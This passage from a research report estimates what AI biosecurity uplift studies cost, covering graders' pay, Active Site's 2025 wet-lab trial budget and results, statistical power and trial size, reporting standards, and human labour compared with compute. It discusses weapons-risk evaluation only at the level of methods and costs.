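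A doctoral student might accept well under $150 an hour, and some academics grade partly out of interest. But even at $76 an hour, four gradings per plan would cost about $216,000, still more than the participants' pay in the high case. Half an hour per grading at $150 an hour would cost nearly the same. Participants would cost as much as graders only if the graders worked both quickly and for low pay.

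### Why more participants mean more grading

Adding one participant to the group that has only a search engine costs $168 to $300 in wages for the six-hour session. Four to six specialists must then each spend an hour reading the participant's plan, which costs another $600 to $2,250. Most of the cost of a larger sample is therefore specialists' pay.

Bringing a group back for a second day has the same limitation. It saves Amazon from recruiting and vetting more people, and comparing two plans by the same person removes some of the differences in ability that were a problem for RAND. The second day produced 178 extra plans for 712 more participant-hours, which cost about $20,000 at $28 an hour. But the extra plans needed at least 712 gradings, which cost about $107,000 at $150 each.

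Disagreement between graders also raises the cost. If every plan needed both extra experts, the study would require 1,418 more gradings than if none did, costing $213,000 to $532,000. Clearer scoring guides and a practice round could reduce the disagreement, though some of it reflects uncertainty about whether a plan would work.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including a condition in which the model does the task alone, which Amazon's three groups did not cover. It shows whether people add anything to the model's work or just pass it on. The condition needs no participants, but in a planning study specialists still have to grade the model's plans. Grading 45 such plans in each of the four fields would add $108,000 to $405,000, at one hour per grading.

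Participants account for more of the expense when they are experts, as in RAND's study, or when they work for weeks on a single plan. RAND used up to 3,600 hours of participants' time to get 15 plans, while Amazon used about 3,900 to get 709. Short individual sessions give researchers many more results to compare, but they shift the expense to graders and are less realistic, since a real attacker might have months to prepare. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their reliance on human graders is costly and hard to scale, and suggest using AI systems for a first round of scoring.

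### When software can mark the answers

Studies avoid most grading costs if their questions have fixed answers. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models, ran such a study with SecureBio. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of in silico (computer-based) biology tasks, some public and some private.

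Ten of the participants, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks on which they could use several leading models from mid-2025 and tasks on which they had only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single longer task and were randomly assigned to do it with or without the models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for many of the questions to 13 hours for a multi-part virology exercise. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

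Zhang and colleagues found that, overall, access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. They report the increase as 4.16 times, but that figure is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference a little. Novices with the models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that the experts answered. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not get the most out of them.

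The 13-hour exercise was an exception. Participants without the models scored about as well as those with them, possibly because the researchers had given everyone the most important scientific paper on the subject. In real life, people would have to find that paper themselves, and a model might help.

This study's wages can be estimated more firmly than Amazon's, because Zhang and colleagues report paying $50 an hour for the programming tasks and $28 for the others. They also list the time limit, the number of tasks and the number of participants per task for each set, which multiply to at most 420 hours of programming tasks and 816 hours of other tasks. At these rates, participants could have earned at most about $44,000 in total. They probably earned less, because they could stop early when they were no longer making progress.

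Zhang and colleagues thought most of the people answering written questions had little reason to cheat by using a chatbot at home, because they were paid by the hour, worked on site as staff and got no bonus for good answers. The company's platform also recorded every request to a model.

Software could mark most of the answers because many questions were multiple-choice. Specialists still had to write a scoring guide for the virology exercise, but only 15 people took part in it. Testing the models alone was also cheap, because the same software could score their multiple-choice answers.

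However, other people had already paid for the questions. METR estimates that the LAB-Bench questions alone cost $2.9 million, and this study used 28 of them. The comparison with experts also required specialists to spend 15 to 30 minutes on each question. A developer that had to create eight new sets of questions and find experts to answer them could easily spend more than Amazon's graders would have cost. Only organisations that already have suitable questions, or can use somebody else's, save money this way.

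A few participants found questions from two of the public sets posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting answers for one of these sets early and gathered more on the others. For the second set, they asked participants not to look at the answers. Private questions avoid this problem, but the organisation that owns them has to pay for writing them and keep them secret.

Questions with fixed answers also do not test whether someone can decide which experiments to run, in what order, and with what equipment. Amazon paid specialists to judge that kind of work, while Scale AI and SecureBio mostly did not have to.

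Mistakes are cheaper to fix in a study like this one, though not free. In the virology exercise, the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants, so they could not use three of the ten scoring criteria for the last part. Running the exercise again with 15 new participants would cost up to $9,750 in wages. If Amazon had made a similar mistake on the first day of its study, it would have paid for 531 more six-hour sessions and for specialists to grade the new plans.

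## What a wet-lab trial costs

A wet-lab trial needs far fewer specialist graders than a planning study because instruments can check most of its results, but it needs a laboratory and participants who will come in every weekday for weeks. Active Site's summer 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped lead it. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants, or $80 for each hour a participant was scheduled.

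### How the trial worked

Active Site tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory skills involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues recruited around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. They accepted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and 81% were undergraduates. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants came in for four hours each weekday, in the morning or afternoon, for a total of 39 sessions. They worked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the second of four containment levels and the one used for ordinary medical research on human cells.

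The trial had five tasks. A warm-up tested whether participants could accurately measure tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and multiplying, join pieces of DNA in a set order, and get human cells to produce a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. The last task was to measure the amount of a particular RNA (a molecule similar to DNA) in a sample.

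Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they could not study the techniques outside the sessions. Everyone first took safety training, online and in person. They also took a four-hour course on using AI models before random assignment, so both arms started with the same preparation.

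Participants inevitably knew which arm they were in, but the staff who judged their work did not. Each participant had a secret code for labelling samples and a nickname for everything else. The two arms worked in separate rooms, and couriers mixed their samples together before handing them over. Three outsiders, who also did not know the arms, decided which participants had attended often enough to count as completing the trial.

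The ethics board approved the plan and every later change to it. In one of these changes, on the second day, Hong and colleagues relaxed the standard for moving on from the warm-up because so few people had met it. A ten-person advisory board, with members from biosecurity, virology and national security, commented on the design and considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous.

### What the trial found

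Only four people in the AI arm and five in the internet arm succeeded at all three core tasks, the trial's main measure. Active Site's own account of the trial gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
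| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest sign that AI helped was in cell culture, where the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, against 62.5% of the internet arm, a significant difference. This subgroup result is weaker evidence than the comparison of everyone, because the people who dropped out may have differed between the two arms.

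Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished the tasks, so it is less reliable than a planned one, but it suggests that a very large effect is unlikely. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

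Many experts had expected a bigger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, collected forecasts from 30 people with a strong record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, such forecasters expected on average that 27% of the AI arm and 12% of the internet arm would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were so low that the trial had much less statistical power than its designers had planned. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models of the time often gave wrong advice about joining DNA, which may partly explain the low rates.

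### What the money paid for

Active Site has not published an itemised budget, but its tax return for the year to 31 May 2025 lists $235,675 of spending on the trial. The return is available on Siviq, a website that republishes the filings of American nonprofits. The first session was 26 days after that year ended, so this money went on design, pilot experiments, approvals and perhaps some early purchases. If METR's total covers the same kinds of expense, about $1.66 million, or 88% of it, was spent later. Active Site had net assets of $1.31 million at the end of May, so it probably still had to raise some of the $1.66 million.

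Participants' pay was one of the largest items. Mercor, a recruitment company, advertised the places in May 2025 at $20 to $22 an hour. The advertisement, titled *Chemistry Specialist*, offered $333.33 a week plus $1,000 for finishing, or $5,000 in total. That total assumed 12 weeks starting on 2 June, but the trial ran for only eight, so the sum each person received is uncertain. At the hourly rate, the 23,868 scheduled hours would have cost $477,000 to $525,000. If Active Site paid everyone the full $5,000, the bill would have been $765,000. Participants' pay therefore probably made up 25% to 40% of the trial's total cost, or slightly less, since some people left early.

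Staff were the other large expense, especially the core team of four who spent more than a year on the trial. Active Site has since advertised for a research associate at $65,000 to $80,000 a year. Besides supervising sessions, the associate tests whether each task is feasible, prepares cells and DNA for participants, checks the samples they hand in and keeps the laboratory stocked. The organisation's tax return lists full-time salaries of $70,000 to $75,000 for its leaders. The trial's paper has 12 authors, ten of whom worked at Active Site, so the staff was larger than four for at least part of the time.

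The table below splits the total using these pay rates. Only the $1.9 million is a reported figure. The low case assumes that the core team worked for one year and six other people worked for three months, all on $65,000 a year. The high case assumes 18 months for the core team and six months for the others, all on $80,000 a year. Both cases add 8% for payroll taxes, which is about what the tax return shows.

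| Item | Low staff and participant costs | High staff and participant costs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' pay | $477,000 | $765,000 |
| Core team of four | $281,000 | $518,000 |
| Six other staff | $105,000 | $259,000 |
| Everything else | $1,037,000 | $358,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,900,000** | **$1,900,000** |

Pay makes up 45% of the total in the low case and 81% in the high one. The rest is "everything else", which includes premises and equipment. Active Site needed room for 70 to 80 people at a time, assuming the morning and afternoon groups were about the same size, with separate space for each arm. It had spent $158,649 on premises in the previous year, before any participants arrived. It also needed incubators, instruments for counting cells and measuring DNA, and a laptop and phone for each person at work. Other expenses were ethics review, insurance, recruiters' fees and the AI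 models. The models cost little because no participant used more than 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge.

The cost of materials is hard to estimate because participants could repeat a task without limit, and beginners waste a lot. Each participant could also send up to eight DNA samples a day to an outside company for sequencing, which shows whether the pieces are in the right order. At an assumed $15 a sample, using the whole allowance for a five-day week would have cost $600. Few participants can have come close to that, since fewer than one in five succeeded at the task.

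The real cost may be higher than $1.9 million. Hong and colleagues thank ten companies and other organisations for help with recruitment, space, equipment, AI training and daily operations, and staff at six AI developers for help with the design and operations. If any of them helped for free or at a discount, a team without the same contacts would have to pay more.

### How the price compares

The wet-lab trial cost more per participant than a planning study but less per hour. Amazon's study of CBRN attack plans cost $1,100 to $3,500 per participant, by the estimate in the previous section, compared with $12,400 for the wet-lab trial. But Amazon's participants worked for only six to ten hours each, and specialists then had to grade their plans, so the study cost $150 to $480 per participant-hour, compared with $80 in the wet lab. Grading can cost less in a wet lab because a machine can count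 living cells in minutes, without paying a virologist to judge them.

Adding one more participant to the 2025 trial would have cost less than the $12,400 average. It would have meant $3,100 to $5,000 in pay, plus materials and a place at a bench, while the costs of the design, the approvals and most of the staff's time would have stayed the same. The added cost stays this low only until the laboratory is full, after which a larger trial needs another shift, a second site or a longer season.

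METR argues that money is a smaller obstacle than people assume. It points out that the LAB-Bench questions cost even more than the trial, though it puts the Virology Capabilities Test at only $0.4 million. It thinks the scarce resource is staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation well. The modest salaries in the estimate above support this to some extent. Four people who could design a clinical-style trial, set up a laboratory and manage 153 beginners could probably earn more at a drug company. If Active Site had paid them $150,000 each, the core team would have cost about $650,000 for one year instead of $281,000.

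### How the design kept the price down

Active Site saved money by supplying the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. It could buy one set of equipment for participants to share, and they did not spend time finding suppliers, placing orders or waiting for deliveries. At the advertised rates, each extra week of the trial would have cost $61,000 to $67,000 in participants' pay alone.

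It also separated the tasks. In a real project, someone who failed to join the DNA would have nothing to put into the cells. In the trial, staff gave participants ready-made DNA for the virus task, so people who had failed at the DNA task could still attempt it, though everyone first had to succeed with the cells. Only about one in six participants succeeded at joining DNA. Without the ready-made DNA, Active Site would have paid the other five in six for weeks without learning whether they could make a virus.

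The pieces of DNA were also ready-made. In January 2026 the same organisation, under its old name, Panoplia Laboratories, advertised a job called *Molecular Biology Technician* that involved making genes from much shorter pieces. It offered $30 an hour for six weeks at five hours a day, plus $1,000 for completing the tasks. The maximum of $5,500 per person is more than a participant in the 2025 trial would have earned for attempting all five tasks. It is unclear from the advertisement whether the work was part of a trial, but the pay gives an idea of the cost of adding even one of the missing steps.

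Using harmless materials reduced both the risk and the cost. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, and neither the bacteria nor the virus causes disease. A dangerous virus would have required stricter containment, more supervision and background checks, and an ethics board would have been unlikely to let undergraduates work with it unsupervised.

Hong and colleagues also saved money by recruiting students on their summer break, who were available for half of every weekday at about $20 an hour. Splitting them into two shifts halved the number of benches needed. There were no teachers to pay because the study tested what beginners could do without one.

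These choices limited what the trial could test. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show whether a beginner could set up a working laboratory or carry a whole project through. Testing that would mean following people for much longer, and most of them would probably fail early. A trial in which nearly everybody fails costs as much as one in which half succeed, but provides less evidence about whether AI helps.

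### Other wet-lab trials

Other public wet-lab studies of AI help are rare, and those that Hong and colleagues found were short, had ten participants or fewer, or both. One was a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which novices used bacteria to make insulin. Los Alamos paid for it from its internal research budget, and OpenAI provided the models and advice on how they work. The laboratory already had the buildings, equipment and biologists, so the extra cost of the small pilot was probably low, but it has not published a figure.

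Active Site recruited for more laboratory work in 2026. Its job advertisement, *Research Protocol Technician*, sought people with little laboratory experience to work with or without an AI model for eight weeks, from 26 June to 21 August. Active Site then advertised a second round, from 24 September to 20 November. The tasks again included growing human cells, joining DNA and inserting DNA into cells.

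Both rounds offered $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400. After public holidays, each round had 40 four-hour sessions, so a participant who attended every session would earn $4,200 in wages, or $4,430 to $6,600 with the bonus. That is roughly a third more than the $3,100 to $5,000 estimated for 2025.

The total cost depends on how many people took part. The advertisements mention about 40 other researchers working alongside each participant, which could mean 40 in each half-day session or 40 in each round. If it was 40 per session, the two rounds had about 164 participants, slightly more than the 2025 trial, and their pay came to between $727,000 and $1.08 million. If it was 40 per round, there were about 82 participants, who together earned $363,000 to $541,000. Active Site already had much of the equipment and a tested design, so its other costs may have been lower than in 2025.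 The advertisements do not name a funder.

These rounds appear to be the new study of novices that MATS's page *Active Site* mentions. On the page, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, invites fellows to work on the data, which Active Site expects to include conversation logs, laboratory notebooks, surveys and results for each task. The page mentions help for experts only as one of the other subjects Active Site is considering.

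### Why a trial with expert teams would cost more

Besides misuse by beginners, developers worry that AI could help a team of trained scientists design a new weapon. METR expects trials that test this to be substantially harder to run than the 2025 trial, because expert teams are harder to recruit, success is harder to define in original research, and the work needs closer oversight.

Recruitment has the most obvious effect on price. At the $76 to $150 an hour used for specialists earlier in this report, 23,868 hours of experts' time would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million. The low figure is almost the cost of the entire 2025 trial. These figures assume that 153 trained biologists could leave their jobs for half of every weekday for two months. Those who could might not be typical biologists, and the others would probably want more than their normal rate.

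A trial that tests teams needs more people than one that tests individuals, because each team produces only one result, as in RAND's 2024 planning study. In teams of three, 153 experts would produce only 51 results to compare. Getting 153 results would take 459 people and, at the same hours and rates, $5.4 million to $10.7 million in pay.

Experts would need less time than beginners for familiar techniques. If they took a quarter of the hours, 153 experts working alone would cost about $450,000 to $900,000, close to what the beginners earned. But researchers would learn little from such a trial, because experts can already carry out familiar techniques without AI. Researchers would have to set a problem hard enough that AI could make a difference, and that would take longer.

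Harder problems are also more expensive to assess. In the 2025 beginners' trial, an instrument could count the living cells, and software could compare a participant's DNA with the correct sequence. A new design has no correct sequence, so researchers would have to either build and test it in the laboratory or pay other specialists to judge it, as Amazon did with its attack plans.

Oversight would cost more too. Experts trying to invent something could produce dangerous knowledge even with harmless materials, whereas beginners repeating textbook techniques are very unlikely to. Researchers would have to vet the participants, control their notes and files, and decide in advance when to stop an experiment. They might also have to keep the results secret, which would make it harder to share the expense with other organisations. Using a realistic stand-in for a weapon would be safer, but someone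 with the relevant expertise would have to design it and show that success with it is informative about the real thing.

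## How many participants does a conclusive trial need?

The 2025 wet-lab trial recruited 153 people but could not settle its main question. Only nine completed all three core tasks, too few to show whether AI made no difference or helped moderately. A larger trial could have settled it but would have cost more, and how much more depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect.

### Statistical power

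Suppose AI doubles a beginner's chance of completing the core tasks, from the 6.6% seen in the internet arm to 13.2%. In a trial with 76 people per arm, about five people would succeed without AI and about ten with it. But either number would often vary by two or three by chance, so the trial could easily end with seven successes in each arm, and the researchers would miss a real effect.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A trial with 90% power misses such an effect one time in ten. To limit false alarms, researchers usually call a result significant only if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The 2025 trial used a one-sided test, which can detect a gap only in the AI's favour and needs fewer people than a test for a gap in either direction.

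The usual formula for comparing two success rates is:

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- n is the number of people in each arm.
- p₁ is the expected success rate without AI, and p₂ is the expected rate with it.
- zα reflects how many false alarms the researchers accept. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test.
- zβ reflects the power they want. It is 1.282 for 90% power.

The expression in square brackets measures how much results vary from person to person. It is small when nearly everyone fails and largest when about half succeed. The gap between the two rates is squared, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

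Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The formula gives 8.56 × 0.393 ÷ 0.0467, or 73 people per arm. A common refinement, which allows for both arms having the same true rate if AI makes no difference, gives 75, the figure they reported. The calculations below use the refined version. The team aimed to recruit 160 people to allow for dropouts, and recruited 153.

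### Why the 2025 trial was too small

The planners expected 53% of the internet arm to succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. But they greatly overestimated success at the other two tasks, expecting 58.5% to succeed at joining DNA and 42% at producing the virus, when 18% and 12% did. Because the main measure required success at all three tasks, these errors compounded.

Hong and colleagues later calculated that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed the effect if AI had doubled the odds. It had 73% power to detect a tripling. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so doubling them would raise a 6.6% success rate to 12.4%, and tripling them would raise it to 17.5%.

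Better forecasts would have helped only a little. Outside forecasters expected success rates of 12% and 27%, which would have called for about 118 people per arm. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies. A pilot with 20 beginners attempting only the DNA task would probably have exposed the biggest error, since the planners' assumption implied about 12 successes and the true rate about four. Paying each beginner $5,000, the top of the earlier estimate for participant pay in the full trial, would have cost $100,000.

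Power is mainly useful for planning a trial. Once the results are in, a confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. For the core tasks, the trial's 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet arm's success rate. The data are compatible with AI doubling the success rate or cutting it to a quarter, but not with a fivefold increase.

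### What larger trials would cost

The table below shows how many people a trial would need to detect various effects, assuming a 6.6% success rate without AI, a one-sided 5% test and 90% power. The dollar amounts are illustrations calculated here from the reported 2025 total of $1.9 million. One column assumes that all costs rise in proportion to the number of participants, at about $12,400 each. The other assumes $5,000 per participant for pay and materials, plus a fixed $1.135 million, which is the remaining 60% of the 2025 total.

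| Success rate with AI | People per arm | Total people | All costs variable | Most costs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% (1.4 times the baseline) | 1,800 | 3,600 | $44.7 million | $19.1 million |
| 13.2% (double) | 350 | 700 | $8.7 million | $4.6 million |
| 21.6% (15 percentage points higher) | 90 | 180 | $2.2 million | $2.0 million |
| 33% (five times) | 40 | 80 | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |

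The cost assumptions change the estimate much less than the size of the effect does. For a trial designed to detect a rise of 15 percentage points, the two estimates differ by only $200,000. Designing it to detect a doubling instead adds between $2.6 million and $6.5 million.

The estimates in the "most costs fixed" column are probably too low for the larger trials. At about 150 people a summer, a trial of 700 would need nearly five summers in a laboratory like the one used in 2025, or five such laboratories, each with its own premises and supervisors.

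People who use the results therefore have to decide which effects matter to them. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. An example in *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses 30 points as one of several warning signs, and a trial with about 30 people per arm could detect that. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If nothing smaller would change a decision, the 2025 trial was about twice as large as necessary. But a pandemic could be so deadly that a much smaller increase in its likelihood would matter, and then even 700 people might be too few.

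Ruling out an effect is also different from detecting one. If AI gave no help, a trial with about 240 people per arm would have a 90% chance of showing that any gain was smaller than 6.6 percentage points, the size of the doubling in the table.

### Getting more information from each person

Researchers can also reduce the number of participants they need by choosing an outcome that more people achieve. Detecting the 1.4-fold gain that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task would take about 1,800 people per arm on the full set of core tasks, but only 77 per arm on cell culture, where 55% of people succeeded without AI.

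The drawback, as Active Site acknowledges, is that single tasks are a less direct test of whether someone can make a virus from start to finish. Someone who can grow cells may still be unable to join DNA. Measuring progress through each task is a compromise. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks and found the AI arm ahead at 21 of them. A statistical model of these steps gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. This evidence cost little extra because it came from the same participants.

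### The case for description over power

Some researchers think that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power at all. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) described the Los Alamos pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience took part. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Over three days, each tried to insert a gene into bacteria, get the bacteria to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin, and prepare a sample for testing.

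On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one of the five who had the internet but not ChatGPT. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least as large as the seemingly large one on the first attempt about 26% of the time. With one success in the internet group, all five people with ChatGPT would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

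Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They also think regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" choice that needs one unambiguous answer. Instead of running the same test on more people, they would split a protocol into stages that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, record the mistakes at each stage, and watch closely how people use the AI.

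Observing participants can suggest safeguards that a success rate alone would not. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers used a form of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and found it distracting. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Such errors could hold back a malicious beginner as well as an honest one, so Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the risk by having models refuse to give detailed instructions for common laboratory equipment.

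Developers make go/no-go decisions when they release a model. Amazon strengthened its radiological safeguards because its model had met criteria that Gupta and colleagues set before collecting data. A detailed account of how people used the model would have helped Amazon design those safeguards, but it could not have shown whether the gain from using it was larger than chance would produce.

Random assignment to large groups evens out differences between people, so those differences are also a weak argument against hypothesis tests. In a group of five, though, one unusually talented person can change the result by 20 percentage points.

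Describing behaviour well is also expensive. Romero-Severson and colleagues want staff to watch participants at all times, ideally with several people taking notes independently. At $50 an hour, each observer would cost $7,800 to watch one participant for all 156 hours of a trial like the 2025 one, more than the participant is paid.

They also suggest that if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, at least 100 people should have access to the AI, so that researchers are likely to see a form of uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63%, and a 95% chance would take about 300 people. A descriptive study that followed this rule of thumb could be larger than a trial designed to detect a rise of 15 percentage points.

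The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that larger studies are better, other things being equal, and recommend running one or a few large ones and turning the findings into automated tests. Hong and colleagues ran a formal test and also kept the chat logs, which later showed that the models had given wrong advice about joining DNA. Observing participants is useful in a study of any size, but measuring how much a model helps requires enough of them.

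### What small studies should report

Most uplift studies are small. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 of them with researchers, and these ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial of that median size, with 55 people per arm and a 6.6% baseline, could reliably detect only a rise to about 27%, four times the baseline. Studies that use graded scores or easier tasks can detect smaller effects.

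*STREAM (ChemBio)* is mainly a standard for reporting benchmarks, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. It says that cost may force researchers to run small studies, which can still be useful, but that they should state clearly what their study does and does not have the power to show. They should also report how they defined a novice, recruited participants and kept the comparison group away from AI, what AI training they gave, and whether the model's safeguards were on. For more detailed rules, it refers researchers to standards for medical trials.

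The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) call for researchers to register their plans in advance, decide beforehand how large an effect would matter in practice, and report the estimated effect with its confidence interval. They also call for researchers to say when they have too few people to compare subgroups, since testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many participants. For studies that expect little or no effect, the guidelines suggest equivalence tests, which check whether any effect is too small to matter.

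The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI, instead of the usual 5%, because early false alarms could mislead a young field. At that threshold, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 610 people per arm instead of 350, even with a one-sided test, and the illustrative cost would rise to between $7 million and $15 million. The stricter threshold is also a questionable choice for safety testing, because a trial with the same number of participants would miss more real effects, and missing a real danger may be worse than a false alarm.

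The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, compares how much an early version of its Beam model and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements that a workable protocol should contain. Fewer of the plans written with Beam scored above zero, and the highest score was also lower. Reflection states that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant. It nevertheless concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but a study that small could easily have missed a substantial effect.

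## Does human labour cost more than compute?

In biology and chemistry, human labour costs at least ten times as much as compute in every study with enough published detail for an estimate. In cybersecurity, labour makes up most of the cost of building a test, but compute can be the largest expense when testers rerun it. The fields differ mainly because people must do laboratory work by hand, while a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself.

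### Biology and chemistry

The clearest example is Active Site's wet-lab trial, because Hong and colleagues recorded how many tokens each person in the AI arm used over the eight weeks. The totals ranged from almost none to 1.4 million. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models available by the end of the trial, cost $75 per million tokens of output, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). If all 77 people had used as much as the heaviest user, and Active Site had paid that price for every token, the bill would have been:

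77 × 1.4 million × $75 per million = $8,085

That is 0.4% of the trial's reported cost of $1.9 million. Participants' pay alone came to an estimated $477,000 to $765,000.

The real bill could have been higher. GPT-4.5 was also available and may have cost more per token. Providers also charge for the earlier part of a conversation, which a model rereads with every new message, and the recorded totals may leave this out. Participants sent an average of 23 messages a day, or about 69,000 in total. The table's estimate uses 20,000 tokens of earlier conversation per message, at Claude Opus 4.1's input price of $15 per million. Active Site may instead have bought monthly subscriptions, so the last row shows the cost if it paid each of the three AI companies $200 a month for every user.

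| Assumption | Compute cost | Share of $1.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses 1.4 million tokens at $75 per million | $8,085 | 0.4% |
| The same, at twice the price | $16,170 | 0.9% |
| First row, plus rereading earlier conversation | $28,800 | 1.5% |
| Three subscriptions per person for two months | $92,400 | 4.9% |

Compute is also a small share of the cost in tests that need no laboratory. In Amazon's planning study, which covered chemical as well as biological weapons, 353 people used the model for one day each. If each had used as many tokens as Active Site's heaviest user did in two months, the compute would have cost about $37,000 at the same price. The study's other costs are an estimated $572,000 to $1.85 million, mostly for graders.

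Compute is an even smaller share of the cost of expert red-teaming. A specialist who spent 150 hours with a model would use about $100 worth of tokens at the pace of Active Site's heaviest user. The specialist's time would cost $22,500 to $56,250.

### Why people cost so much more

An uplift study measures what people can do, so most of the money has to go to people. In Active Site's wet-lab trial, the 76 participants in the internet arm had no access to AI, but paying them still cost an estimated $237,000 to $380,000 because the trial needed a comparison group.

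Laboratory work also takes a fixed amount of time. Human cells need days to multiply before a participant can move them to a new dish, and the company that sequenced participants' DNA took up to 24 hours to return each result. A developer can run 77 conversations with a model at once and finish in minutes, but spending more does not make cells grow faster. Participants in the AI arm sent a message about once every ten minutes, so for most of each session Active Site was paying for hands-on work, reading and waiting.

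The specialists who grade the results are scarce, so they charge high rates. At the $375 an hour The Future Society assumed, one hour of an expert's time costs as much as five million tokens at $75 per million. That is more than three times as many tokens as the heaviest user in the trial used in eight weeks.

Specialists also have to read a great deal, including the plans in studies like Amazon's and the chat logs from wet-lab trials. METR lists going through hundreds of pages to find where the models gave wrong advice as one of the open problems in running these trials. Software could search the logs for particular words, but someone who knows the biology has to recognise a plausible mistake.

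### The human labour inside automated tests

With automated benchmarks, most of the money goes to the people who write and check the questions. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. The virology test has 322 questions and LAB-Bench more than 2,400, so both cost roughly $1,200 a question. That would pay for about three hours of a specialist's time at $375 an hour or eight hours at $150, which is plausible for writing a difficult question, having colleagues try it, and correcting it.

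The figure for LAB-Bench probably comes from a grant. *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*, a page from the charitable foundation Good Ventures, lists an award of $2,946,250 over two years to FutureHouse, the nonprofit that created LAB-Bench. The award was for "benchmarks" in general, and the page does not name LAB-Bench, which came out only four months after the grant. FutureHouse may have spent some of the money on other tests, so LAB-Bench may have cost less than $2.9 million.

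Running a finished benchmark is cheap. If a model used 5,000 tokens on each of LAB-Bench's 2,400 questions, a full run would cost about $900 at $75 per million tokens. A developer could repeat that run more than 3,000 times before spending as much on compute as the questions cost. But models tend to outscore the experts within months, so METR considers a benchmark's annual cost closer to a trial's than its one-off price suggests.

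Human comparison scores are another large expense. RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of AI research engineering, has seven tasks with a limit of eight hours each. Hugging Face puts the compute cost of one pass through all seven at $140 to $840. For comparison, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts. If every attempt took the full eight hours, the 568 hours of labour would cost $85,000 at $150 an hour, or $213,000 at $375.

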